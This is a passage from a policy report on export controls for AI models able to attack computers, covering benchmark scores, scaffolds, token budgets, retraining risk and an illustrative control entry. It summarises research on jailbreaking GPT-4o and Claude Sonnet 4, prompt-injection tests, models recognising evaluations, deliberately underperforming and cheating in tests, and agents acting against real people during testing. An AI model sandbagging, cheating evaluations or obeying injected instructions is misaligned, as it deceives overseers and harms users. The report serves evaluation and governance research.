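Unlike Z.ai, Moonshot tried to make its model itself less capable of attacks. It announced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026, and the weights became public on 4 November. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model has the same base as Kimi K3 and differs mainly in its post-training. Moonshot used much more reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success.

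The company removed cyberattack material both from the training texts and from the environments in which the model practised, according to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA. It said it did not want to publish weights that would extend the absolute limit of cyber capability. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results of Moonshot's in-house test, which asks models to exploit real software flaws:

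| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a competing open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |

Removing the cyberattack material lowered the score by 9.5 points, but the new training as a whole raised it by nearly 48. Without the cuts, the score would have risen by about 57 points, so they prevented only about a sixth of the increase. Most of the improvement must have come from material that Moonshot kept. Its model also scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of AI programming agents, close to the 66.4% of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. This supports the view that exploit writing depends largely on ordinary programming skill, which makes it hard to remove the ability to write exploits without also removing the ability to program.

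Even the effect of the cuts is uncertain. All four scores match whole numbers of tasks out of 21: 19, 18, 17 and 7. Moonshot's test may therefore have had only 21 tasks, or a multiple such as 42. With 21 tasks and one attempt at each, the model solved two fewer tasks with the cuts than without them. If the two versions were equally able and their results independent, a gap of at least two tasks would appear about half the time. A gap as large as the rise from 7 to 17 would appear by chance less than once in a hundred tests.

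Moonshot's figures also cannot be compared with Anthropic's. Kimi K3 solved a third of the tasks in Moonshot's test but completed no exploit on ExploitBench in the joint government test, so Moonshot's tasks are probably easier or its scoring more generous. Kimi K3.1 Pro's 81% therefore does not mean that it is a better attacker than GLM-5.3, which scored 12.2%. Maier pointed out that outsiders could not check Moonshot's numbers before the weights came out. They could test the released model online in the meantime, but they still cannot test the unpublished version trained without the cuts.

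According to Moonshot's figures, the cuts moved its model from above DeepSeek's to below it. The company in effect applied the principle of foreign availability to itself. Governments use this principle when they set computer thresholds by what buyers can already get elsewhere. An attacker who wants a stronger open model than Kimi K3.1 Pro can download DeepSeek's. But if every developer stays just below the best published model, a less careful company raises the limit for all of them when it releases a stronger one.

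### Can later training restore the ability?

Anyone with a model's weights can train it further, and some of the developer's precautions are harder to undo this way than others. Training a model to refuse requests is the weakest precaution because it leaves the model's abilities intact. Researchers showed as early as 2023 that a small amount of extra training can remove the refusals.

Removing the knowledge from the training data works better, at least for some subjects. In *Deep Ignorance*, Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on text filtered to remove material related to biological threats. The models resisted up to 300 million tokens of further training meant to restore the missing knowledge, but they could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt.

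Kimi K3.1 Pro probably has less protection. O'Brien and colleagues filtered the data before training began, whereas Moonshot started from Kimi K3, which could already exploit some flaws. A filter can also find the specialised facts involved in biological threats, but the skills for writing exploits overlap with those for repairing software. Later training can add a lot of capability, since Moonshot raised the Kimi K3 base from 33.3% to 81% without the cyberattack material. Training on the missing material would probably recover at least part of the 9.5 points, though nobody appears to have published such an attempt.

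Skill and money limit who can do this. In August 2025, before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss, OpenAI trained a version of it on hacking challenges, as a well-equipped attacker might. This version was still less capable than OpenAI's closed o3 model. A small group of criminals would have far fewer resources than OpenAI, but a state might have enough. It would also now have a much stronger base model to start from.

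The size of Kimi K3.1 Pro is an obstacle too. At one byte each, its three trillion parameters take up three terabytes. An Nvidia H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a user needs about 38 H100s just to load the model. Storing the parameters less precisely reduces this number, but training the model takes more memory than running it. A company can easily rent that many chips, but most hobbyists can't.

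Because a model can be trained further after release, a score in a control entry describes only the version its developer released. A cautious regulator could also ask for the score after a fixed amount of further training on attacks, as in OpenAI's experiment. This test would measure how capable of attacks a buyer could make the model, but the result would depend partly on the testers' skill at training models.

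### Chokepoints after release

The two Chinese models offer a way to check where the chokepoints Khawam has in mind might be. His essay appeared on 29 September, the same day as Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3, whose weights had been public for a month.

The strongest point of control comes before the weights are published. Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3 two weeks after opening the model to online users, and Moonshot waited twelve days. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy on AI safety, told Baptista and Chen that to his knowledge no Chinese laboratory had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before Z.ai did. A government could use the delay to test the hosted model and stop the release. However, CAISI published its assessment nearly three weeks after the GLM-5.3 weights came out, and the results from Irregular and Japan's institute followed about two months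 after the release. Outside testers would have to work much faster or get the model earlier to influence the decision to release it.

Only China can easily make these two developers delay a release. Its draft list would not have applied to GLM-5.3, whose weights were already public in August. Kimi K3.1 Pro, in the three-trillion-parameter class, exceeds the draft's limit of two trillion, but Moonshot would need only an automatic licence to publish it. The United States could test both models and warn its own companies about them, but it could not have stopped either release by requiring an export licence.

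Washington has more influence over chips, which developers need before they have a model to publish. However, Constantin notes that in July the White House accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips. If the accusation is true, the chip controls did not stop the company from building a leading model, though they may have raised its costs.

Chip controls are set at too large a scale to stop someone from running a model once its weights are released. The American data-centre rule of November 2026 covers sites with more capacity than about 760 H100s, but a user could load Kimi K3.1 Pro on 38. The rule is also limited to data centres that serve companies from China and other embargoed countries, so it does not apply to a criminal who rents chips in Europe.

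Companies that host models are a better chokepoint for Kimi K3.1 Pro than for a small model, because few people can run a three-trillion-parameter model at home. A host can screen requests, watch for signs of an attack and close accounts. If American hosts did this, careless users would lose the easiest way to misuse the model, and determined ones would have to find a foreign host or rent hardware and run the model themselves. American defenders might also lose convenient access unless the hosts made exceptions for them.

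Governments can also control what people build on the published weights. Wassenaar's entry 4.D.4 would probably cover a version of GLM-5.3 that a company trained further to produce intrusion software and sold privately abroad. This would affect commercial suppliers, who need customers and can lose a licence. A gang that modified the model for its own use would export nothing, and if it attacked from abroad, it would also be outside the reach of export laws in its victims' country.

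Khawam's claim therefore holds for these models in a limited sense. Controls on hosts and modified versions can make misuse harder, but neither can take the published files away from someone who already has them. A host must look at what its customers do, and 4.D.4 applies based on what a seller designed, so neither control depends on whether GLM-5.3 scores 12% or 14%. A capability threshold matters most before publication, when the difference between those scores could decide whether the weights are released.

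## One small model, two scores: how the test set-up changes the result

An evaluator has to run a model inside a scaffold, and the scaffold may account for much of the result. In one small test, reported in *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026) had a very small language model look for nine security flaws that they had planted in a program. With specialised tools around the model, the complete system found all nine. Without the handcrafted tools, the model pointed to the right line of code for two flaws and could not trigger any of them.

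The researchers claim that tests of offensive AI count the surrounding system's work as the model's, and that they also overstate harm.

### Nine flaws in 550 lines

The target was a C program of about 550 lines in five files. Its flaws were all of different kinds and included a login secret written into the code and several errors that corrupt memory. The researchers also included safe uses of functions that are often dangerous, to mislead tools that only search for keywords. The model, Liquid AI's LFM2.5-1.2B-Thinking, has 1.2 billion parameters, and Kimi K3 has more than 2,000 times as many.

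The complete pipeline had two phases. In the first, seven copies of the model read the source code in different roles, and a program searched it for fixed patterns of dangerous code. A further step sorted the findings into standard categories. The second phase was fuzzing, which means running a program on many unusual inputs to make it fail. The researchers had written the starting inputs by hand, and a tool called AddressSanitizer reported memory errors. The whole process took about four minutes on a consumer laptop.

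For the comparison, the researchers switched off the search patterns, the handwritten inputs and the sorting step. A flaw now counted only if the model cited the vulnerable code or wrote an input that crashed the program. Two of the model's six citations matched planted flaws, and it named the right category for one of those. None of its inputs caused a crash, and some contained only placeholder text.

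In the complete pipeline, conventional tools found nearly all of the nine flaws. By reading the code, the model found only one, the login secret, which a simpler search had also found. The pipeline might therefore have found all nine without a language model. An evaluator who used the pipeline as a capability test would have given the model a perfect score, even though it contributed almost nothing.

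This is a very small experiment, which the researchers call a case study. They improved the scaffold through five versions against the same nine flaws, so its perfect score is weak evidence of how it would do on other software. The model's own results also varied, and the same set-up could cite none of the flaws in one run and four in another. The researchers did not test a larger model, which might have found all nine without help. The experiment shows that a score can be due almost entirely to the scaffold, but not that this is usual.

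### Other comparisons of scaffolds

Larger studies have found scaffold effects of different sizes. Riegler and colleagues cite the AgentFlow project, in which the same model reportedly passed between 20% and 80% of 89 computer tasks, depending on the scaffold. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) found that changing the scaffold shifted a Claude Opus model's accuracy by up to 28 percentage points. He had predicted that more capable models would depend less on the scaffold, but on the harder tasks Anthropic's most capable model gained the most from a structured one.

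Programming results vary much less between scaffolds. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, found differences of 0 to 8 points, and only the largest was clearly more than chance variation. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) covers three models, including GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, on 642 tasks. The choice of scaffold explained 0.3% of the variation in whether a run succeeded, compared with 2.7% for the choice of model and 32% for the task.

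The programming studies compared competent general-purpose scaffolds with one another, whereas Riegler and colleagues compared a specialised scaffold with very little scaffolding. Switching between good general scaffolds probably doesn't change a score much, but a specialised attack scaffold could change it a great deal, and a serious attacker has reason to build one.

### When a test overstates harm

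For their other claim, Riegler and colleagues used five copies of the same small model to attack the safeguards of GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. The copies made 225 attempts on each target to obtain instructions for explosives, a phishing email or help with breaking into a computer. They shared the prompts that worked and recombined them over 15 rounds. Each target judged the other's answers. One researcher then read every answer judged a success and kept only those with concrete, usable steps.

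| Measure | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Successful according to the AI judge | 60.9% | 40.0% |
| Usable harmful content, checked by a person | 45.8% | 0% |
| Harmful under a published rubric, two automated graders | 42.7% and 44.0% | 11.6% and 4.9% |

The judge had often mistaken Claude's structured refusals for compliance. A buyer who rejected every model with a success rate above 30% would have rejected both models and missed the difference between them. The figure of zero depends on the judgment of one person, who read each answer once and kept no record of individual decisions. But the gap between the two models also appears in the automated graders' scores.

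Errors in test software can have the same effect. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026) re-examines a test of whether instructions hidden in a document or message can make a model misuse its tools. The original software reported that 62.8% of attacks on a small Llama model succeeded. But it had replaced 38 of the intended attacks with one crude attack, and it had counted the model's legitimate use of email and a database as a security breach. After the correction, none of 43 attacks succeeded.

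Both cases concern how easily someone can manipulate a model, not how well it can attack computers. Success is easier to recognise in a hacking test because an exploit either works or does not, but mistakes are still possible. An early version of the nine-flaw pipeline also reported a perfect score, but it had read the names of the flaws from comments in the code.

### Who should assess the system?

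Riegler and colleagues conclude that the duty to assess a capability should fall on whoever controls the complete system and can foresee what it will do. In their experiment, that is whoever built the scaffold. They find the same principle in the EU's existing Cyber Resilience Act, which makes a manufacturer that builds open-source software into its product responsible for the security of the whole product.

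The EU's AI Act has no clear role for someone who builds a scaffold around another company's model. The European Commission's guidance treats a company that modifies a model as the model's provider only if the modification uses more than about a third of the original training compute, and building a scaffold uses no training compute.

The proposed duty would apply to evaluators, buyers and companies that report or rely on capability figures. The researchers don't expect criminals to comply. Developers would still have to publish their scores as lower bounds and describe the test conditions. Before releasing a model's weights and losing control of it, a developer would have to test what others could get the model to do.

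This proposal fits the exporter's duty to apply for a licence when a company sells a model and a scaffold together, because the company can test the complete system. The developer of an open-weight model exports only the model. The person who adds the scaffold may live in another country and export nothing, so the proposal would make published figures more accurate without bringing that person under control. Riegler and colleagues concede that uncertainty about what others will achieve with a model is also the best argument for restricting access, since it gives the developer a reason to withhold the model.

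### The budget

An evaluator has to decide when to stop a model that has not yet solved a task. Evaluators usually limit the number of tokens, counting everything the model reads and writes, including its reasoning. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested how much this limit matters for cyberattacks.

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes tests on private tasks, conducted together with Irregular. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solvable only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of points, so the score *s* at a budget *B* is approximately

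*s*(*B*) = *s*₀ + *g* log₂(*B*/*B*₀)

where *s*₀ is the score at a starting budget *B*₀ and *g* is the gain per doubling. AISI gives the example of a model that scores 5% at 2 million tokens and might reach 30% at 50 million. Those figures imply a gain of about 5.4 points per doubling. If the law set a threshold of 20%, this model would need a licence if the official test allowed more than about 14 million tokens, and no licence if it allowed fewer.

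An attacker can afford larger token budgets. A run with the 50-million-token limit cost AISI about $10 on average and always less than $60. At that average price, an evaluator who tries 100 tasks five times each spends $5,000. An attacker could spend the same money on 500 attempts at a single target.

Harder tasks need more tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates the longest cyber task that a model can complete 80% of the time, measured in hours of skilled human work. For the best models, the estimate rose from about 2 hours to 14 when the token budget rose from 2.5 million to 50 million. With a budget below 30 million tokens, no model completed AISI's simulated attack on a corporate network, which would take an expert about 20 hours. In earlier tests on the same network, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%. AISI's *Measuring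 AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* notes that the operator needed no particular technical skill to get this improvement.

Token budgets matter less in some other fields. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) found that all ten models on AISI's shorter cyber tasks were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens. But on SWE-Bench Pro, a programming test, raising the budget from 16 million to 30 million tokens added only 0.3 points. Evaluators can therefore find a sufficient budget for some tests by raising it until the score levels off, but nobody has yet found that point for these cyber tasks.

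### Tools and leaked answers

The tools an evaluator provides can also change a score. In *CTFusion*, Lee, Bae and Yun (2026) tested AI agents on problems from "capture the flag" contests, in which players attack a practice system to find a secret string, the flag. One agent solved 12.59% of a public collection of old problems without web search and 24.07% with it.

Much of this improvement came from copying. The researchers found 63 cases where the agent took the flag from a website or other public source, and eight where it used a published solution. If the percentages are averages over all 180 problems and the study's three models, they correspond to 68 and 130 solutions. The copied flags could then account for the entire gain, although some may have been repeats. But banning web search would make the test less realistic, because human contestants and attackers use it.

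Realistic tools can also be dangerous. AISI gave agents internet access in a cyber evaluation to match what an attacker would have, and in a few runs the agents took action against real people. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests and tightened internet access before resuming most evaluations (*Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). Scores from before and after such a change may not be comparable, even for the same model.

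A model can also produce an answer without searching for it, if the solution was in its training data. Lee and colleagues compared the old problems, which came from contests between 2017 and 2023, with five live contests whose solutions were not yet public. The average success rate was 14.4% on the old problems and 6.3% in the live contests, though some of the gap may be because the live problems were harder. In another test, the researchers told two models to rely only on their own reasoning, not on knowledge of the particular problem. Their combined success rate fell from 13.6% to 9.7%, but the instruction may also have discouraged them from using legitimate knowledge.

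### Thirty-six dollars of effort

Someone who wants a better score can work on the prompt, the scaffold or the model itself. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) tested how far an attacker could get without outside help. They used an open-weight programming model with 32 billion parameters and problems from a hacking contest for high-school students. On its first attempt, the model solved 58% of the test problems.

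The researchers then allowed eight hours of computing on an H100 chip, which cost less than $36. They tried more attempts, longer attempts, prompts that the model rewrote after each failure, changes to the scaffold, and further training on 33 of the model's own successful runs. Rewriting the prompts worked best, raising the score by more than 40% relative to the starting score, to at least 81%, without changing the model's weights.

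Part of the gain came from allowing several attempts, which an attacker cannot always make. The problems were also easy by professional standards. Still, an evaluator who reported 58% would have given the model's score for one attempt with a standard scaffold, and a buyer could have exceeded that score the same day.

### When the model recognises a test

Some models can tell an evaluation from ordinary use. *Evaluation Awareness*, a publication from the AI policy think tank IAPS, reports that in AISI's tests Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but said so in only 2.3% of interactions. An evaluator who only searched its answers for remarks about being tested would have missed most cases.

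It is much less clear how far this changes results. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reviews conflicting evidence. One research team trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test. Another found that reasoning models' behaviour changed little when their output stated that they were being tested. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) compares several measures of test recognition across 37 open models and finds a significant correlation in only one of 15 pairs. Telling models that they were being tested helped weak models but hurt strong instruction-tuned ones.

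None of these studies gives a figure for a hacking score. Recognizing a test probably matters more when the test measures whether a model will do harm than when it measures skill, because recognition does not give a model the ability to write an exploit. But researchers have shown that models can deliberately underperform, so a low score could conceal skill. Models also sometimes cheat in tests, and AISI treats the number of cheating attempts it detects as a minimum.

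### Would a fixed protocol be enough?

Hardware ratings also depend on agreed conditions. The formula for computers counts only 64-bit operations, and exporters must rate a machine in its fastest mode. The ratings are still useful, even though a different formula would give different numbers. A law could likewise specify the tasks, scaffold, tools, token budget and number of attempts for an AI test, and define a model's capability as its score under those conditions.

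This would make tests much more repeatable, because two laboratories that followed the same protocol with the same weights should get the same score, apart from chance. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, describes a score at a fixed expenditure as already the usual way to report a test. AISI sometimes uses a limit of 2.5 million tokens and a simple scaffold, although it knows that these settings understate what models can do. Without the limit, the best models succeeded so often that AISI could not estimate the length of task they could handle.

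A test protocol can also be reasonably realistic for a model that stays on its developer's servers. Customers can build their own scaffolds, but the developer can monitor and limit how they use the model.

The comparison with hardware fails for open-weight models because a chip's rating is its theoretical maximum, while a model's score under a test protocol is closer to a minimum. No software can make a chip run faster than its rating. But someone who downloads a model's weights doesn't have to follow the protocol, and can use a better scaffold, allow ten times as many tokens or keep trying for a month.

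Testing at a fixed token budget may even rank models in the wrong order for such a user. AISI found that newer models gain more from additional tokens than older ones, so two models with equal scores at 2.5 million tokens could have very different scores at 50 million. McFadyen and colleagues therefore recommend comparing models over a wide range of budgets and reporting the whole curve of scores.

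Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, suggest that evaluators would do better to choose test conditions by asking what an actor with given resources could get out of a model in a given time. An evaluator might, for example, set the test budget to match the money and skills of a criminal gang. This would bring the score closer to the harm the model could do, though the researchers accept that a developer may not foresee everything later users will try. They also point out that some attackers have assets no tester can match, such as a government's collection of undisclosed software flaws.

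Even a well-chosen protocol would become outdated after a model's weights were released. Computation gets cheaper, and once someone publishes an effective scaffold, anyone can copy it. If officials later raised the budget in the protocol, a model they had cleared might exceed the threshold, but they could not recall the copies of its weights.

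## Drafting a control entry for cyber-offensive capability

A control entry based on a test score must specify the conditions of the test, because the scaffold and the token budget can determine the result. No published control list yet contains such an entry for the ability to attack computers.

Kolja Brockmann of SIPRI has suggested that Wassenaar's members or the EU add entries for specific sensitive AI technologies, with parameters that make models and training data easier to classify. His example is facial recognition, a single function with obvious measures of performance, such as how often a system mistakes one person for another. Hacking ability is a harder case because general-purpose models acquire it largely as a by-product of programming skill. Brockmann warns that export controls cannot cover every transfer of widely applicable models without seriously disrupting AI development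 and trade. An entry on cyberattacks would therefore have to rely almost entirely on its parameter to separate dangerous models from ordinary ones.

### Wording already in use

AI developers have written capability thresholds of their own. After the 2024 AI safety summit in Seoul, twelve companies published frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework, for example, set a threshold at models that remove existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations. Other thresholds use phrases such as "material uplift", where uplift means the extra ability a model gives an attacker over the tools already available.

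*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The best framework scored 34% and the median was 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, often because it used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without any measurable condition. Several companies also measured risk relative to their competitors, which could let standards slip across the industry.

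Two engineers with identical test results could disagree about whether an uplift is "material". That is tolerable when a company judges its own product, but an exporter who could be prosecuted needs to know beforehand which uplifts count. California's SB-53 already has a similar problem. The law provides for fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues note that nobody yet knows what counts as a violation.

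The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) has produced something closer to a test standard, an assessment of AI agents that find vulnerabilities. It announced the first results in October 2026. According to 人民邮电报's *中国信通院发布AI漏洞挖掘能力标尺，360图龙锋全国首个通过评估* (2026), the assessment has 12 requirements in four dimensions: the variety of targets, the complexity of tasks, the degree of automation and the accuracy of the findings. It covers the agent's work from obtaining the code to confirming the flaw and writing the report. The first product to pass, Tulongfeng from the Chinese security company 360, combines a security model with a swarm of specialised agents.

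CAICT tests the complete system and requires reproducible findings, and a control entry could do the same. But the newspaper reports no pass marks, and the assessment is meant to help buyers compare products. A company in 360's position will try its best to pass, while an exporter who wants to avoid a licence has a reason to score low. Officials could treat any score that a company advertises to customers as evidence against a low score in its export test.

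### An illustrative entry

The following text is an illustration. No government has proposed it, and a real drafting committee would have to justify every number in it.

**Entry 4.D.X (illustration)**

1. **Item.** Model weights, alone or with a scaffold, including weights that someone has trained further. The first publication of weights counts as an export. Weights that are already lawfully public are not controlled.
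2. **Capability.** Working without human help, the item writes exploits that run code of the tester's choice on the target. Only complete exploits count.
3. **Tasks.** Testers use the current version of the Reference Suite, which has at least 400 independent, unpublished tasks. A separate set of practice tasks is public.
4. **Effort.** Testers switch off all safeguards and may spend up to $50,000 on further training. They allow 50 million tokens per task and use whichever scaffold did best on the practice tasks, including any that the exporter sells.
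5. **Limit.** The item needs a licence unless the test shows with 95% confidence that its success rate is below 20%. All official test runs count.
6. **Defenders.** No licence is necessary for a private transfer to someone who will use the item only to test or repair systems with the owner's permission, and who stores it securely. This does not apply to embargoed destinations.
7. **Expiry.** Each version of the suite expires after six months and the 20% limit after twelve, unless the participating governments renew them.
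8. **Catch-all.** An authority may require a licence for an item below the limit by a written notice that names the capability and the evidence. The notice expires after 60 days unless the authority publishes a rule for all comparable items.

### What the entry covers

Exporters sell models with and without scaffolds, so the item clause has to cover both. Testers can run a complete hacking system as its customers would, but they must supply their own scaffold when the exporter offers only weights.

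Without the sentence on first publication, the entry would achieve little, because the General Software Note exempts software in the public domain and a developer could avoid needing a licence by publishing the model. The sentence on first publication is also the one most open to challenge in American courts, because it requires permission before publication.

Counting only complete exploits removes the ambiguity that probably led to two very different ExploitBench scores for GLM-5.3. The entry also wouldn't cover models that only find flaws, which helps defenders. But the test doesn't measure other skills attackers use, such as moving from one machine to the next. A model that writes exploits badly might still run a ransomware campaign with exploits other people have published.

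### How hard the testers try

The effort clause matters most for open-weight models, because their users can do everything it allows. At about $4.50 an hour for an H100 chip, the rate in Wei and colleagues' experiment, $50,000 buys roughly 11,000 chip-hours, enough to run 100 chips for more than four days.

A criminal group could afford $50,000 of training, and a state could spend far more. Moonshot's removal of cyberattack material from Kimi K3.1 Pro would lower the model's score under this clause only if that much training could not restore its cyberattack skills.

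The clause does not limit the number of attempts within its 50 million tokens, so a model can fail and retry repeatedly, as an attacker with a copy of the weights could. Runs of this size cost the UK's AI Security Institute about $10 on average. Running 400 tasks would therefore cost around $4,000, though writing 400 unpublished tasks would cost much more.

Testers use the practice tasks to choose the scaffold so that luck doesn't inflate the official score. If they instead ran three equally good scaffolds on the secret tasks and reported the highest result, the score of a model with a true success rate of 20% would rise by up to 1.7 points on average.

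### Who has to prove what

Suppose a model solves 88 of the 400 tasks, a score of 22%. For a score *s* on *n* independent tasks, the one-sided 95% bounds are approximately

*s* ± 1.645 √(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n*)

which gives 18.6% and 25.4%. The limit of 20% lies between them. If the state must prove that the true rate is above 20%, it fails, because the rate could plausibly be as low as 18.6%, and the developer may export the model freely. If the exporter must prove that the rate is below 20%, the exporter fails too, because the rate could be as high as 25.4%, and the model needs a licence.

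| Rule | Licence needed from | Result at 22% |
|---|---|---|
| State must prove the rate is above 20% | 94 tasks solved (23.5%) | Free |
| The score alone decides | 80 tasks solved (20%) | Licence |
| Exporter must prove the rate is below 20% | 68 tasks solved (17%) | Licence |

The effective limit depends on who bears the burden of proof. If the exporter does, a developer who wants an 80% chance of clearance needs a model with a true success rate of about 15% or lower. If the state does, officials have an 80% chance of catching a model only once its true rate reaches about 25%.

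Using more tasks narrows the gap between the bounds. With 1,600 tasks, the bounds around 22% would be 20.3% and 23.7%, and the model would need a licence under every rule in the table. The gap is wider when tasks resemble each other. If the 400 tasks came in groups of ten on the same software, with a modest correlation of 0.1 within each group, the bounds would be 17.3% and 26.7%.

The illustrative entry puts the burden of proof on the exporter because a low score may only mean that the testers did not try hard enough, and nobody can recall published weights if the test turns out to be wrong. The exporter also knows the model best and can pay for a longer test if the result is close. But an exporter who could keep taking new tests would eventually pass one by chance, so all official runs count. A model exactly at the limit passes about one test in twenty, and ten separate tests would give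 it roughly a 40% chance of passing at least once.

The best argument for the opposite rule comes from free speech law. In *Freedman v. Maryland*, the Supreme Court put the burden of proof on the censor, and an American court that treated model weights as speech might likewise put it on the state. The state would then have to set a lower limit or pay for more tasks to get the same protection.

A prosecutor would only have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the exporter skipped the test, or exported the model without a licence after it failed. The model's true success rate would not have to be proved, so criminal penalties are less of a problem than they seem.

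Small developers would need a cheaper way to show that a model falls below the threshold. If a model solves none of 40 randomly chosen tasks, the upper bound on its success rate is about 7%, so testers could stop there and clear it for a tenth of the cost of the full test.

### Defenders, expiry and notices

The defenders' clause follows the exclusions that Wassenaar's members added for vulnerability disclosure and incident response in 2017. It covers only private transfers, since a developer who publishes weights cannot choose the recipients. A criminal could still pose as a security firm to obtain a model under the clause. American policy already favours giving defenders such models. The executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities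 get access to advanced models where appropriate.

The limit is absolute, so unlike China's proposed top-ten test, it does not move when a competitor releases a better model. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, argues for this kind of measure in *Red Lines* (2026). A Chinese system that can run a cyber campaign by itself endangers American security whether or not an American system is better. CNAS also thinks rankings breed complacency when the American lead grows and defeatism when it shrinks.

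An absolute limit still needs to be tied to harm, and the 20% figure is not. Officials could have professional security testers attempt the same tasks, and set the limit at the score of a team whose skills they would not want available to every criminal. Even a well-founded limit loses its purpose once anyone can download models that exceed it, so the expiry clause requires governments to decide each year whether the licence requirement still keeps anyone from obtaining this capability.

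The catch-all clause covers skills the test misses and models that prove more dangerous than their scores indicate. Its conditions respond to the complaints about the June letter to Anthropic. The authority must name the capability, and it cannot restrict one company for months while similar products stay on sale.

Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, object to using capability evaluations as the main legal trigger for governments to halt dangerous training runs, because a test cannot reveal failures that nobody thought to test for. They would use compute as the trigger and evaluations to adjust the compute limit. When a model reached a given level of performance with less compute than earlier models, regulators would lower the limit, with a substantial safety margin.

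Their objection is strong against a rule meant to catch every catastrophic risk, but weaker against an entry that covers only one known danger. In applying the illustrative entry, officials could still use a compute trigger to identify which developers to contact before training ends.

### A consensus that includes Russia

Any of Wassenaar's 42 members can block such an entry, though the regime seems the obvious place for it. SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls* reports that a Russian veto stopped several additions to the lists. Wassenaar has no mechanism to expel a member, and according to CSIS's *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy*, an expulsion would need the agreement of all 42, including the state concerned. CSIS adds that even without a veto, a new technology can take up to three years to reach the list.

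The Wassenaar Arrangement still works. Its *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) records that members updated entries on lasers, cameras, seabed surveying equipment and parachutes, and removed certain temperature sensors and underwater lights that no longer had military significance. These were mostly revisions of familiar entries. Members would find it much harder to agree on a new control for hacking models, under which many of them would refuse licences for Russian buyers.

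Two parts of the illustrative entry would work especially badly in a body that decides by consensus. If the limit expired unless members renewed it, Russia could end the control by withholding its agreement. The members would also have to keep the test tasks secret, even though they include Russia, whose hackers most of the others defend against.

As a possible compromise, Wassenaar members could agree only on the definition of the capability and leave the threshold, the test suite and the renewals to national authorities. Exporters would then at least have one definition in 42 countries, though the definition would still need Russia's consent.

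### Controls agreed by smaller groups

The United States and a growing number of allies have worked around the veto by writing the same entries into their national lists. An analysis by the International Institute for Strategic Studies, summarised in The Quantum Insider's *Western Quantum Export Controls Are Evolving Into an Industrial Strategy* (2026), traces this practice to Russia's obstruction of list updates after 2022. In 2024 France, the United Kingdom, Canada, Italy, Spain, Japan and others introduced controls on technologies such as quantum computers and semiconductor equipment. Covington's *US Implements Plurilateral Export Controls Framework and Additional Controls* (2024) calls the participants the "so-called 'Wassenaar Minus One' group".

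The American version rewards countries that adopt equivalent controls. In September 2024 BIS created a licence exception, Implemented Export Controls, that lets exporters send listed items to these countries without applying for a licence. CSIS counted eleven eligible countries and 24 technologies, though not every country qualified for every technology.

The EU adds controls through its common list, which binds all 27 member states. In May 2025 the member states told the Commission that they had all accepted commitments to control additional items, according to a European Commission (2025) explanatory text, and the Commission then added those items to the list. The University of Liège (2025) describes the update as covering risks that the EU states endorsed but on which the international regimes could not agree unanimously. A further update in September 2026 added some advanced computing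 chips (The Brussels Times, *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential*, 2026).

| | Wassenaar | American licence exception | EU list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must agree | All 42 members | Each country adopts its own control | Member states commit; the Commission amends the list |
| Can Russia block it? | Yes | No | No |
| Same rule for everyone? | Same text, national licensing | Differs by country and technology | Same list, national licensing |

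The American method would suit a capability test best. A country could join for this one entry by adopting the same test suite and decision rule, and members could exchange secret tasks under their existing intelligence agreements. In return, developers in member countries could send each other model weights without a licence.

Smaller groups have their own drawbacks. Companies must follow several lists that differ in detail, and CSIS notes that this is hardest for small firms. European governments also worry that China would see such a group as directed against it. Most importantly, an agreement among American allies would not cover the developers of GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro. CSIS estimates that fewer than 40 countries will enforce strict controls and that nearly 150 are in a "grey zone" of weak oversight.

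### Yearly lists and monthly models

Zhipu released GLM-5 in February 2026 and had reached GLM-5.3 by August. Wassenaar's plenary did not meet in that time. National law adds more delay. The EU's September 2026 update reflects decisions that Wassenaar's members took in 2025, and AEB's *Check your material master* reports that the Official Journal published the update only on 19 November 2026.

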